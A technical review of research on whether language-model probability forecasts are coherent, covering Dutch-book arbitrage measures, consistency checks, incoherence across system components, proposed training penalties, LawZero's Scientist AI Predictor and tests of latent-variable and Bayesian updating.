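Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate scores with one, the profit a bettor could guarantee, in their follow-up paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A bookmaker who never changed prices would lose an unlimited amount to a Dutch book, so they imagined one who adjusts the price as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from p to q earns log(q/p) if the statement is true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

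Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The bettor does best by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the statement is true, the bettor loses 0.106 on the first market and gains 0.117 on the second. If it is false, the bettor gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. Either way the profit is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but the same formula gives a profit of 0.057 because a logarithmic scale gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

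They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used another 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. They built sets of related questions from these for ten checks and asked each question separately. The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, some tested both with and without instructions to reason in writing. The table gives o1-mini's failure rate on the questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between average profit and Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

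| What the probabilities must satisfy | o1-mini fails | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
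| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The law of total probability | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

o1-mini failed the wording check nearly as often as the negation check. Much of its trouble with negations may therefore have been ordinary variation between sessions, which would also upset two versions of the same question.

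Across all ten checks, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for news questions. A second score, based on how far the answers lie from those of a coherent forecaster with random errors, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues hope that coherence can be used to estimate accuracy when the outcome is years away. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because it comes from little more than a dozen forecasters, many of them variants of one another, and better models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The checks on conditional probabilities correlated more strongly than MMLU did on both sets of questions, while several other checks had almost no predictive value.

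Making a forecaster more coherent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, then replaced its forecast with the bettor's corrected price. The forecasts became more coherent on whichever check the program used, but their results on the other checks and their Brier score did not reliably improve. As they point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, the wording check and the law of total probability.

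### Dutch books against stock forecasts

A model can pass all of these small checks and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives each of three teams a 50% chance of winning a league, and a 0% chance to any two of them winning it together. The chances for any two teams are consistent because they add up to 100%, but the chances for all three add up to 150%, which is impossible.

Andrews and Sarkar avoid this gap by looking for the best Dutch book over all the events they ask about. Let pᵢ be the probability the model states for event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against the event. If outcome j occurs, the bettor's payoff is the sum over all events of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is

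max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

The bettor chooses stakes that make the profit in the worst outcome as large as possible, and the limit on total stakes keeps that profit finite. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly.

In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's scaled return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These sum to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the range, the bettor collects a third on one part and pays out a third on the whole. If it falls outside, none of the tickets pays. The bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111 either way.

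The arbitrage profit also measures how far the three forecasts are from being coherent. Making them coherent requires closing a gap of 0.0334, and the smallest changes that do this raise each part by 0.0111 and lower the whole by 0.0111. The parts are then 0.4111 and 0.3944, and the whole is 0.8056, which is their sum apart from rounding. In general, the arbitrage profit equals the largest change to any one probability in the nearest coherent forecast, where "nearest" means that this largest change is as small as possible. The two are equal because the bettor's guaranteed profit stays the same if an opponent picks the outcome first, using any probability distribution. The bettor then does best by staking everything on the event where the opponent's probability differs most from the model's, so the opponent picks the distribution that makes this largest difference as small as possible. Dragonevskiy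 (2026) acknowledges in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that the equivalence is older than language models.

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but not its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model gave a probability for each event to four decimal places, with a separate session for each event.

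They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but 345,500 of the 365,100 elicitations used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It came out before the first of the dates, so it could not have seen the returns in training.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models. Its mean profit was 0.0021 per unit staked (95% confidence interval 0.0015 to 0.0027). The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding to four decimals could alone produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. GPT-OSS-120B's mean is therefore about what a pair summing to 1.004 would give, an error a user would not notice. Mistral's mean is equivalent to a pair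 summing to about 1.4, which could badly mislead a user.

Profits varied about a hundredfold, while Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 in accuracy. The Brier scores are close together largely because nobody can predict much about tomorrow's return from the last 60. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave the same bell-curve probabilities every day would score about 0.205. Most of the models' errors are therefore unavoidable, whereas a forecaster who knew nothing about stocks could be perfectly coherent.

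### More events, more context, more incoherence

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and asked about each separately and about combinations, such as both falling sharply on the same day. Adding the 16 combinations raised the bettor's profit by 0.0024 on average. Questions that linked the returns of several days also raised it. Some increase is expected, because each extra event gives the bettor another possible bet, which can't lower the best possible profit.

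They therefore also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Each set had the four ranges for one stock and four combinations, each pairing one of these with a range for the other stock. In the linked sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single ranges, so their probabilities should have summed to that range's probability. In the other sets, each combination fell within a different range, so there was no such constraint. The linked sets were more profitable by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days. The entire profit in the original experiment was 0.0021, so a model's score on simple questions is a poor guide to its coherence on connected ones.

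Changes to the prompt had effects that are harder to justify. The 14 events stayed the same in all of these variations:

| Change to the prompt or procedure | Effect on GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns, start from the shares and then apply judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
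| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two events with little logical connection together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the user | Higher for six of seven remarks, at most about tenfold |

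The first two rows look contradictory because both steer the model towards the same frequencies. One possible explanation is that the supplied frequencies give every session the same starting point, while the instructions require the model to count and adjust separately in each session. A headline also allows 14 separate judgements of what the news means.

Averaging helped little because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five passes. The model's incoherence is therefore stable, since it reliably repeats the same slightly incompatible numbers for different questions. o1-mini's answers, by contrast, may have varied between sessions.

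The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Two of the largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock and when the user gave a gut feeling of around 70%. The gut feeling, unlike the coffee remark, could reasonably affect a forecast, so the increase it produced is a less clear failure than it seems. The user's 70% refers to an event in one session and to its complement in another, so a model that gives some weight to the user's opinion has received contradictory evidence. If the model moves a tenth of the way towards 70%, an event at 0.30 rises to 0.34 while its complement stays at 0.70, and the bettor can make 0.02.

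Asking about all 14 events in one session removed almost all the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar take this as a sign that the model can produce coherent forecasts if it is led to consider the related events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) likewise reports that most models gave highly consistent probabilities to the possible outcomes of a single event. But a model can make its answers coherent within one session just by doing arithmetic, so this coherence doesn't show that its answers come from the same distribution when it sees only one question.

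Andrews and Sarkar note other limits on their results. The profit depends on which events they chose to ask about, and all their evidence comes from stock returns. They tested all the variations of the prompt on one model, which they chose because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. Another model might react quite differently to the same changes, and the ranking of the 15 models might change with the prompt. One variation went beyond next-day returns. For a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the next-day figure.

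### Other distances, and what they imply about accuracy

The arbitrage profit looks only at the largest change that coherence requires. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose a family of distances that add up the changes to all the events. Their main example is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the stated probability is q and the coherent one is p, the distance for that event is

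p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The incoherence of a forecast is its smallest total divergence from any coherent forecast. For a statement and its negation, this equals the profit in the formula of Paleka and colleagues. The divergence weights errors differently from the arbitrage profit. A pair of 0.51 and 0.51 and a pair of 0.98 and 0.04 both have an arbitrage profit of 0.01, but their divergences are 0.0004 and 0.0035. If the second pair were the probabilities that a dam will hold and that it will fail, the difference between a 2% and a 4% chance of failure would matter. The divergence is therefore the better measure for rare events, though the arbitrage profit is easier to interpret.

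For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better under a proper scoring rule, whatever happens. Hess and Levine use a theorem by Predd and colleagues that shows how much better. Each proper scoring rule has a matching measure of distance between forecasts, and the nearest coherent forecast scores better than the incoherent one by at least the distance between the two. In the rain example, moving from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 reduced the squared penalty by 0.02 whether or not it rained, which equals the squared distance between the two forecasts.

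We can use this to see how much of the 0.91 correlation follows from the mathematics alone. Mistral Small 3.2's mean arbitrage profit of 0.199 over 14 events implies that it could have improved its Brier score by at least 0.0028 just by making its answers coherent. The best and worst models' Brier scores differed by 0.019. The guaranteed improvement is a small share of that difference, though it is only a minimum, and the rest could come from general ability.

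The theorem covers only the total error over all the events in the set, so it doesn't contradict the failure to improve forecasts by correcting them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. The larger win can't be more likely than the smaller one, and the nearest coherent forecast is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the correction makes the first forecast less accurate and the second more accurate. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but a user who cares only about the first question is worse off.

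Yuan and colleagues reasoned that the written arguments behind the two forecasts might help determine which one to trust. They took forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, on 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. Another model wrote related questions for each one, such as its negation or a stricter version. A smaller model, trained on earlier questions, then revised each group of forecasts after reading them and their reasoning. On the original questions, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast without reading the reasoning improved the score by 2.8%, and averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. When they withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement fell to 2.7%.

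These results also show that a capable forecaster can be quite incoherent before correction. GPT-5.1's mean squared error on negations was 0.047, so the sum of its probabilities for a question and its negation typically differed from 1 by about 0.2. This is surprising because the seven recent models in *Latent Coherence* almost always passed such checks. Web search is a likely reason. The model searches and reasons separately in each session, so it may forecast a question and its negation from different evidence. If so, the incoherence reflects how the system gathers information as much as anything in the model.

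### Coherent components, incoherent systems

The problem is worse when different models answer the related questions. Many AI systems divide a task among components that each see only their own part. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of four components forecasting which sector will produce the largest US initial public offering by an AI start-up in 2026. Each component gave a probability for one sector (infrastructure, model developers, applications or other). Every component passed a coherence check on its own, because a single probability between 0 and 1 can't be incoherent, but the four probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1.

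Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent system only if no logical constraints link the questions that different components answer. For example, if one component gives the probability of a statement and another gives the probability of its negation, each can be coherent on its own, but the two probabilities may not add up to 1.

To measure how often this happens, Kotawala took 469 groups of related questions and four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model's forecasts were first corrected to be coherent across the whole group, and then each answer was taken from a randomly chosen model. Four random assignments for each group gave 1,876 combined forecasts. These were incoherent in 94% of the cases where exactly one of several outcomes must occur, 66% of the negations, 43% of the "or" questions and 33% of the "and" questions, counting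 every deviation, however small. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, 22% to 60% of the average deviation remained, so differences between models explain only part of it.

Using stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) reduced the average distance from coherence from 0.118 to 0.072 but did not make incoherence less frequent, and 98% of the combined forecasts for groups with several outcomes were still incoherent. GPT-5.5 ran without its reasoning mode in this test. Giving each component search results made coherence slightly worse. In a separate test on 20 groups, the average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298 when each component was shown the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1, and the other components' answers.

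Two remedies did work. A program that knows the logical constraints can move the combined forecast to the nearest coherent one in about a millisecond. Alternatively, a reasoning model can coordinate the components and question them repeatedly. In 200 trials, a frontier model in this role always submitted a coherent forecast, using almost seven calls per outcome. In ordinary conversation, though, the system receives no list of constraints, and Kotawala leaves that harder case unresolved.

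The result matters for what we credit with beliefs, because each component of such a system could have perfectly coherent credences while the system as a whole has none. Separate sessions with a single model are similar, since none has access to the others' answers.

### Training on the size of the Dutch book

The simplest way to connect the sessions would be to train the model until its answers agree across them. Andrews proposes having a computer generate events with known logical relations, asking the model for their probabilities in separate queries, and penalising it in training in proportion to the guaranteed arbitrage profit. This needs no human feedback or outcomes, so the supply of training questions is almost unlimited.

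Andrews prefers this penalty to a list of checks because the theorem works in both directions, so if the profit is zero, some probability distribution fits all the answers and no further test of them could show incoherence. A model that learned one rule but broke another, as GPT-4 did with the negation prompt, would not pass. A model could still learn to answer coherently about the tested events and fail on new ones. The number of outcomes also limits the size of each test, because the linear program has to include every logically possible combination, and 20 basic yes-or-no events can have more than a million.

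The proposal assumes that the answers ought to come from one agent. It isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree, so Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions. Within a role, answers to different wordings of the same question should agree, and the penalty would count any disagreement between them.

Training a model for accuracy may also make its forecasts more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions they generated from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores, but not coherence. The model still became more consistent on the long-range questions of Paleka and colleagues. In the earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, correcting forecasts for coherence did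 not reliably improve accuracy. Improving accuracy seems more likely to improve coherence than the reverse, although Chandak, Goel and colleagues changed the model itself, while the GPT-4o mini experiment only edited the model's answers.

Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough and proposes the penalty only as a supplement to other training signals. When Dragonevskiy trained small models against a Dutch-book bettor with no reward for calibration, half the runs ended in uninformative answers.

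## Direct answers compared with answers built from parts

Coherence is also a training target in a much larger proposal. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is designing a system called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that receives a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can estimate the probabilities of several possible explanations of the evidence and combine them. If its probabilities are coherent, both methods give the same number.

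Current language models have had no such training. In *Latent Coherence*, Peter Potash tested whether their direct answers nevertheless agree with answers built from parts.

### Why the two routes must agree

Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close, and nobody knows whether the paper is careful or careless. If the factory closes, it does so in exactly one of these two cases, so the law of total probability applies:

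P(X) = sum over all z of P(z) × P(X if z)

Here X is the closure and z is each possible hidden state, "careful" or "careless". A hidden state, or latent variable, is something the model has to infer because it isn't in the records. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a similar test in which the hidden state can be an attribute of a medical patient.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor's direct answers as fast but "potentially incoherent". The slower route uses a second network, the Explainer, to propose statements that might explain the evidence. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are and how likely the answer is if they are true, and the system averages the results. The training penalty is zero only when every probability equals the Bayesian posterior, which follows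 from the prior assumptions and the data by Bayes' rule. The posterior is a single probability distribution, so a fully trained Predictor would give the same answer by both routes.

The safety of the design depends on direct estimates agreeing with those built from parts, because a disagreement can change whether the system withholds an answer. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system estimates how likely harm is if it releases an answer and how likely harm is if it doesn't, and withholds the answer when the difference is too large. Suppose the threshold is a difference of 1 in log-odds and the risk without an answer is 1%. If the Predictor directly estimates the risk with an answer at 3%, the difference is 1.12 and the system withholds the answer. If the estimate built from parts is 2%, the difference is 0.70 and the system releases it.

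Bengio and colleagues argue that coherence should also discourage misleading explanations. In their view, if an explanation sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements cannot all be consistent, and training penalises the inconsistency.

Scientist AI is still at an early stage, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Predictor will not start from an existing language model, so tests of today's models provide little evidence about whether it will work. Those tests are more relevant to building a similar system by combining existing models' answers.

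### From records to a residual

In one of Potash's items, three invented sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The model reads that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, that 65% of sources are careful, and that claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. It also sees how many of each source's past reports were correct. Potash then asks five questions in separate sessions. The correct answers are:

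- The plant will close: 0.307
- One of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful: 0.258
- The Gazette is careless: 0.742
- The plant will close if the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- The plant will close if the Gazette is careless: 0.374

The parts give 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, the same as the direct answer.

A model's own answers may not fit together so well. Suppose a model gives a hidden state a probability of 0.7, and gives X a probability of 0.9 in that state and 0.3 otherwise. Combining these gives X a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the model's direct answer is 0.65, the two differ by 7 percentage points. Potash measures the gap in log-odds and calls it the residual. The log-odds are 0.62 for 0.65 and 0.94 for 0.72, so the residual is −0.33. A negative residual means that the direct answer is lower than the one built from parts, but either could be closer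 to the truth.

The items come in four families. Some items use reports from sources. Others use inspection logs, from which the model has to infer which of three faults a machine has and then how likely the machine is to fail within 30 days. Both kinds come in a full version, which states every probability, and a qualitative version, which uses phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

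A third family of questions is about the effect of an action. In one item, a table covers 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Of the batteries that technicians charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity, but the technicians had used slow charging mostly for the better, newer batteries. To find what share would keep most of their capacity if technicians charged every battery slowly, the model has to weight the success rate of slow charging on each line by that line's share of all the batteries: 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526. Statisticians call this the back-door adjustment. The hidden-state formula has the same form, but here the table contains every number the model needs.

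The hardest items are built from HoVer, a dataset of claims that combine several facts. Potash had Gemini 3.8 Flash split each claim into parts and replace the names with invented ones, so that models could not answer from memory. One claim is that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes the author Corwin Ashby, and that Ashby's books cover certain subjects. The model reads reports on these parts from sources of varying reliability. The hidden state is either whether the middle part is true (here, that the publisher publishes Ashby) or whether a particular source is careful. These items also have full and qualitative versions.

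Potash generated all the items from known probabilities, so each question has a correct answer. He kept only items whose correct probabilities for X and for the hidden states lay between 0.1 and 0.9, so that any incoherence would be easier to detect.

### Separating noise from incoherence

A residual can come from random variation as well as from judgements that don't fit together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one wording for each negation and didn't test paraphrases as a control. Potash asked the questions for 60 items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

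Suppose the residuals for one item are −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. The direct answer is too low for the parts in every wording, so the incoherence is persistent. If the residuals are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, they average zero and the problem is instability. Potash calls the variation between wordings rewording noise. An average over three wordings still contains a third of the noise variance, so he subtracts it:

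persistent residual = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

Here r̄ is an item's average residual over the three wordings, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over all items. If every item looked like the first example, r̄² would be 0.09 and σ² would be 0.01, so the persistent residual would be 0.29. If every item looked like the second, the expression under the square root would be negative, and Potash would set the result to 0.

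The distinction matters in practice because averaging several answers reduces noise but not persistent incoherence. The term "rewording noise" is slightly misleading. The model answered each wording only once, so the noise also includes the variation that appears when a model answers the same question twice.

### Seven models

Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts. The mean residual in the table is the average of the absolute values for 90 items in their first wording. The other two measures are calculated from the items with three wordings.

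| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
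| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

On the ordinary probability scale, direct answers and answers built from parts differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference between GPT and Opus could easily be due to chance. Both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

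GPT has the lowest mean residual but is one of the four models with detectable persistent incoherence. Opus is not one of the four, even though its interval reaches as high as GPT's. GPT's answers vary less, which makes a small inconsistency easier to detect. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the persistent measure squares the residuals, which gives large ones extra weight. Half of DeepSeek's residuals were below about 0.013, but a few were large and stayed large in every wording.

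Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but apparently for different reasons. GLM's residuals scatter around zero, so averaging several answers should reduce them, whereas more of Gemini's incoherence remains when the wording changes. Their intervals overlap, though, so confirming this difference would take a larger test.

The size of the residuals depended heavily on the kind of item, as four of the models illustrate:

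| Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults, full | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| News sources, full | 0.000 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Machine faults, qualitative | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.110 |
| News sources, qualitative | 0.152 | 0.176 | 0.261 | 0.382 |
| Multi-step claims, full | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.376 |
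| Multi-step claims, qualitative | 0.164 | 0.230 | 0.641 | 0.798 |

When a short item gave all the numbers, the models could calculate the answer, and the residuals were close to zero. Vague language alone did little harm, since most models handled the qualitative machine faults well. Haiku had trouble with multi-step claims even when it had every number. All four models had the most trouble when items combined several steps with vague evidence.

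The models also did well on the battery items, except for one on which DeepSeek and GLM each made the same kind of mistake. When asked what would happen if technicians charged every battery slowly, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, the success rate among the batteries they had actually charged slowly (132 out of 196). The correct answer was 0.605, which DeepSeek would have reached by combining its own answers to the separate parts.

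The persistent incoherence varied in direction from item to item, so a fixed correction could not remove it. On multi-step claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its answers about the parts implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower. This counts against the idea that language models share one human-like bias. If all models pulled their answers towards one half, as the Bayesian Sampler does, their direct answers to a given multi-step item would all differ in the same direction from the answers built from parts.

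For every model, the probabilities of the hidden states summed to 1 with a median error of at most 0.02. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much less coherence on forecasting questions. When models gave their answers in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and coherence rule had violations in more than half of the cases. Filbry and colleagues counted violations, whereas Potash measured their size, and their models included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5. Forecasting questions also require background knowledge, which a model may use differently in each conversation, while Potash's prompts contain all the evidence.

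### Large residuals as a warning of error

Because Potash knew the correct answers, he could check whether incoherent answers were also less accurate. Within every model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1.

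Part of this correlation is mechanical, because two answers to the same question that differ by 0.5 can't both be within 0.2 of the truth. If the errors of the two routes were independent and followed the same bell curve, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37 from this effect alone. Haiku's 0.40 is barely above that, and the 95% intervals exclude 0.37 only for GPT, Grok and GLM.

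The comparison is rough because real errors are not independent. If a model takes "usually" to mean 70% when the item's hidden number is 85%, both routes may be wrong by a similar amount, and much of the error cancels in the residual, which weakens the correlation. Differences in difficulty between items strengthen it, because a hard item can cause errors in both routes.

The link is partly mechanical, but that doesn't matter for finding unreliable answers. Even without an answer key, a large residual shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but both can still be wrong when the residual is small, because they may share the same mistake.

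It is harder to know which answer to keep. When the residual was above 0.5, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini, 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Haiku. GPT had only two such cases and Opus four, too few to judge. Over all cases, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth between 39% and 49% of the time, depending on the model, so using it in place of the direct answer would not generally improve accuracy.

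Other ways of dividing a question can help. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a model reads each piece of evidence separately and judges how strongly it supports each outcome. A fixed formula then combines these judgements with a base rate. This method beat single-pass forecasts based on the same evidence on most measures of accuracy and calibration. It divides a question by evidence instead of by hidden state, and it also removes reports that repeat the same source. Its advantage may depend on having a lot of web material to sort through, while Potash's records are short enough for a model to work through in one pass.

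### Longer reasoning did not help

The two most coherent models reasoned the least, with about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. Grok, GLM and Gemini used 9 to 18 times as many and were less coherent. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Comparing different items within one model can also mislead, because a hard item can cause both longer reasoning and a larger residual. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of each item. If longer reasoning made answers more coherent, the wording that led to the most reasoning should have had the smallest residual. The correlations between reasoning length and residual ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every interval included zero.

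Reasoning can still help. Filbry and colleagues gave several open models a complete description of an invented world of proteins and asked for the probability of each protein class after a series of experiments. The answers were almost exact with reasoning switched on, but far from correct after only a few experiments with it switched off. The models typically kept checking a correct answer for thousands of redundant tokens. This suggests why the length of the reasoning is a poor guide to the quality of the answer, since further tokens may add nothing once the calculation is complete. Potash never switched reasoning off, so his results concern only the amount of reasoning.

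### A small test with one set of instructions

All the comparisons between models use 95 items, five of them about batteries, and the estimates of persistent incoherence use 57. The broad difference between the best and worst models is reliable, but most of the ranking in between is not. The figures for single kinds of item are even less reliable. In the second table, the rows for full-version machine faults and news sources are averages over only five items each.

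The instructions also varied little. Every session used the same system prompt (the general instruction that precedes the user's question), which told the model to use only the information provided and answer with a single probability. The three wordings changed only the opening of the question, so incoherence that persists across them might still disappear under different instructions. Potash always presented the hidden state as something the model had just learned from a completely reliable check, and never asked it simply to assume the state. Reasoning settings also differed between models, with Grok on low, GLM and DeepSeek on high, and the others on medium.

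Gemini 3.8 Flash helped to write the multi-step items and was also one of the models tested. Claude checked Gemini's work. Any remaining mistakes would distort the accuracy figures more than the residuals, which compare a model's answers only with each other. One researcher ran the study and has published the code and 3,198 items, so a larger test with other prompts would require little beyond paying for the models' answers.

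## Whether models change their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires

Most of the tests so far compare probabilities that rest on the same evidence. Coherence also determines how probabilities should change when new evidence arrives. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

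The prior odds are the odds that a statement is true before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain, and a barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The prior odds of rain are 3 to 7. If the barometer falls, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of 12 to 7, so the new credence is 12/19 = 0.63. On the log-odds scale, this multiplication becomes an addition, −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54. The required step of 1.39 is the same whatever the agent believed before, so it is a convenient standard for judging a model's updates.

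### Expected and observed updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured such steps in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as chat assistants. In one item, an imaginary speaker has a favourite author and a taste in books. The researchers took three kinds of token probability, each in a separate session:

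- Prior: how likely "My favourite author is" is to continue with "Jane Austen", and how likely with "William Shakespeare".
- Likelihood: how likely the speaker is to prefer "social observers" after naming Austen, and after naming Shakespeare.
- Posterior: how likely each author's name is after the speaker has stated this preference.

Comparing two authors at a time avoids having to list every possible author. Suppose the model gives Austen a prior of 0.02 and Shakespeare 0.04, a ratio of 0.5. If the preference is three times as likely after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the posterior ratio should be 1.5. If the model gives both names a posterior of 0.03, the ratio is 1, so it has doubled instead of tripling. The expected update is log 3 = 1.10, and the observed update is log 2 = 0.69.

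GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories such as novelists, which yielded 6,460 comparisons per model. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives a small and a large model from each of the five families:

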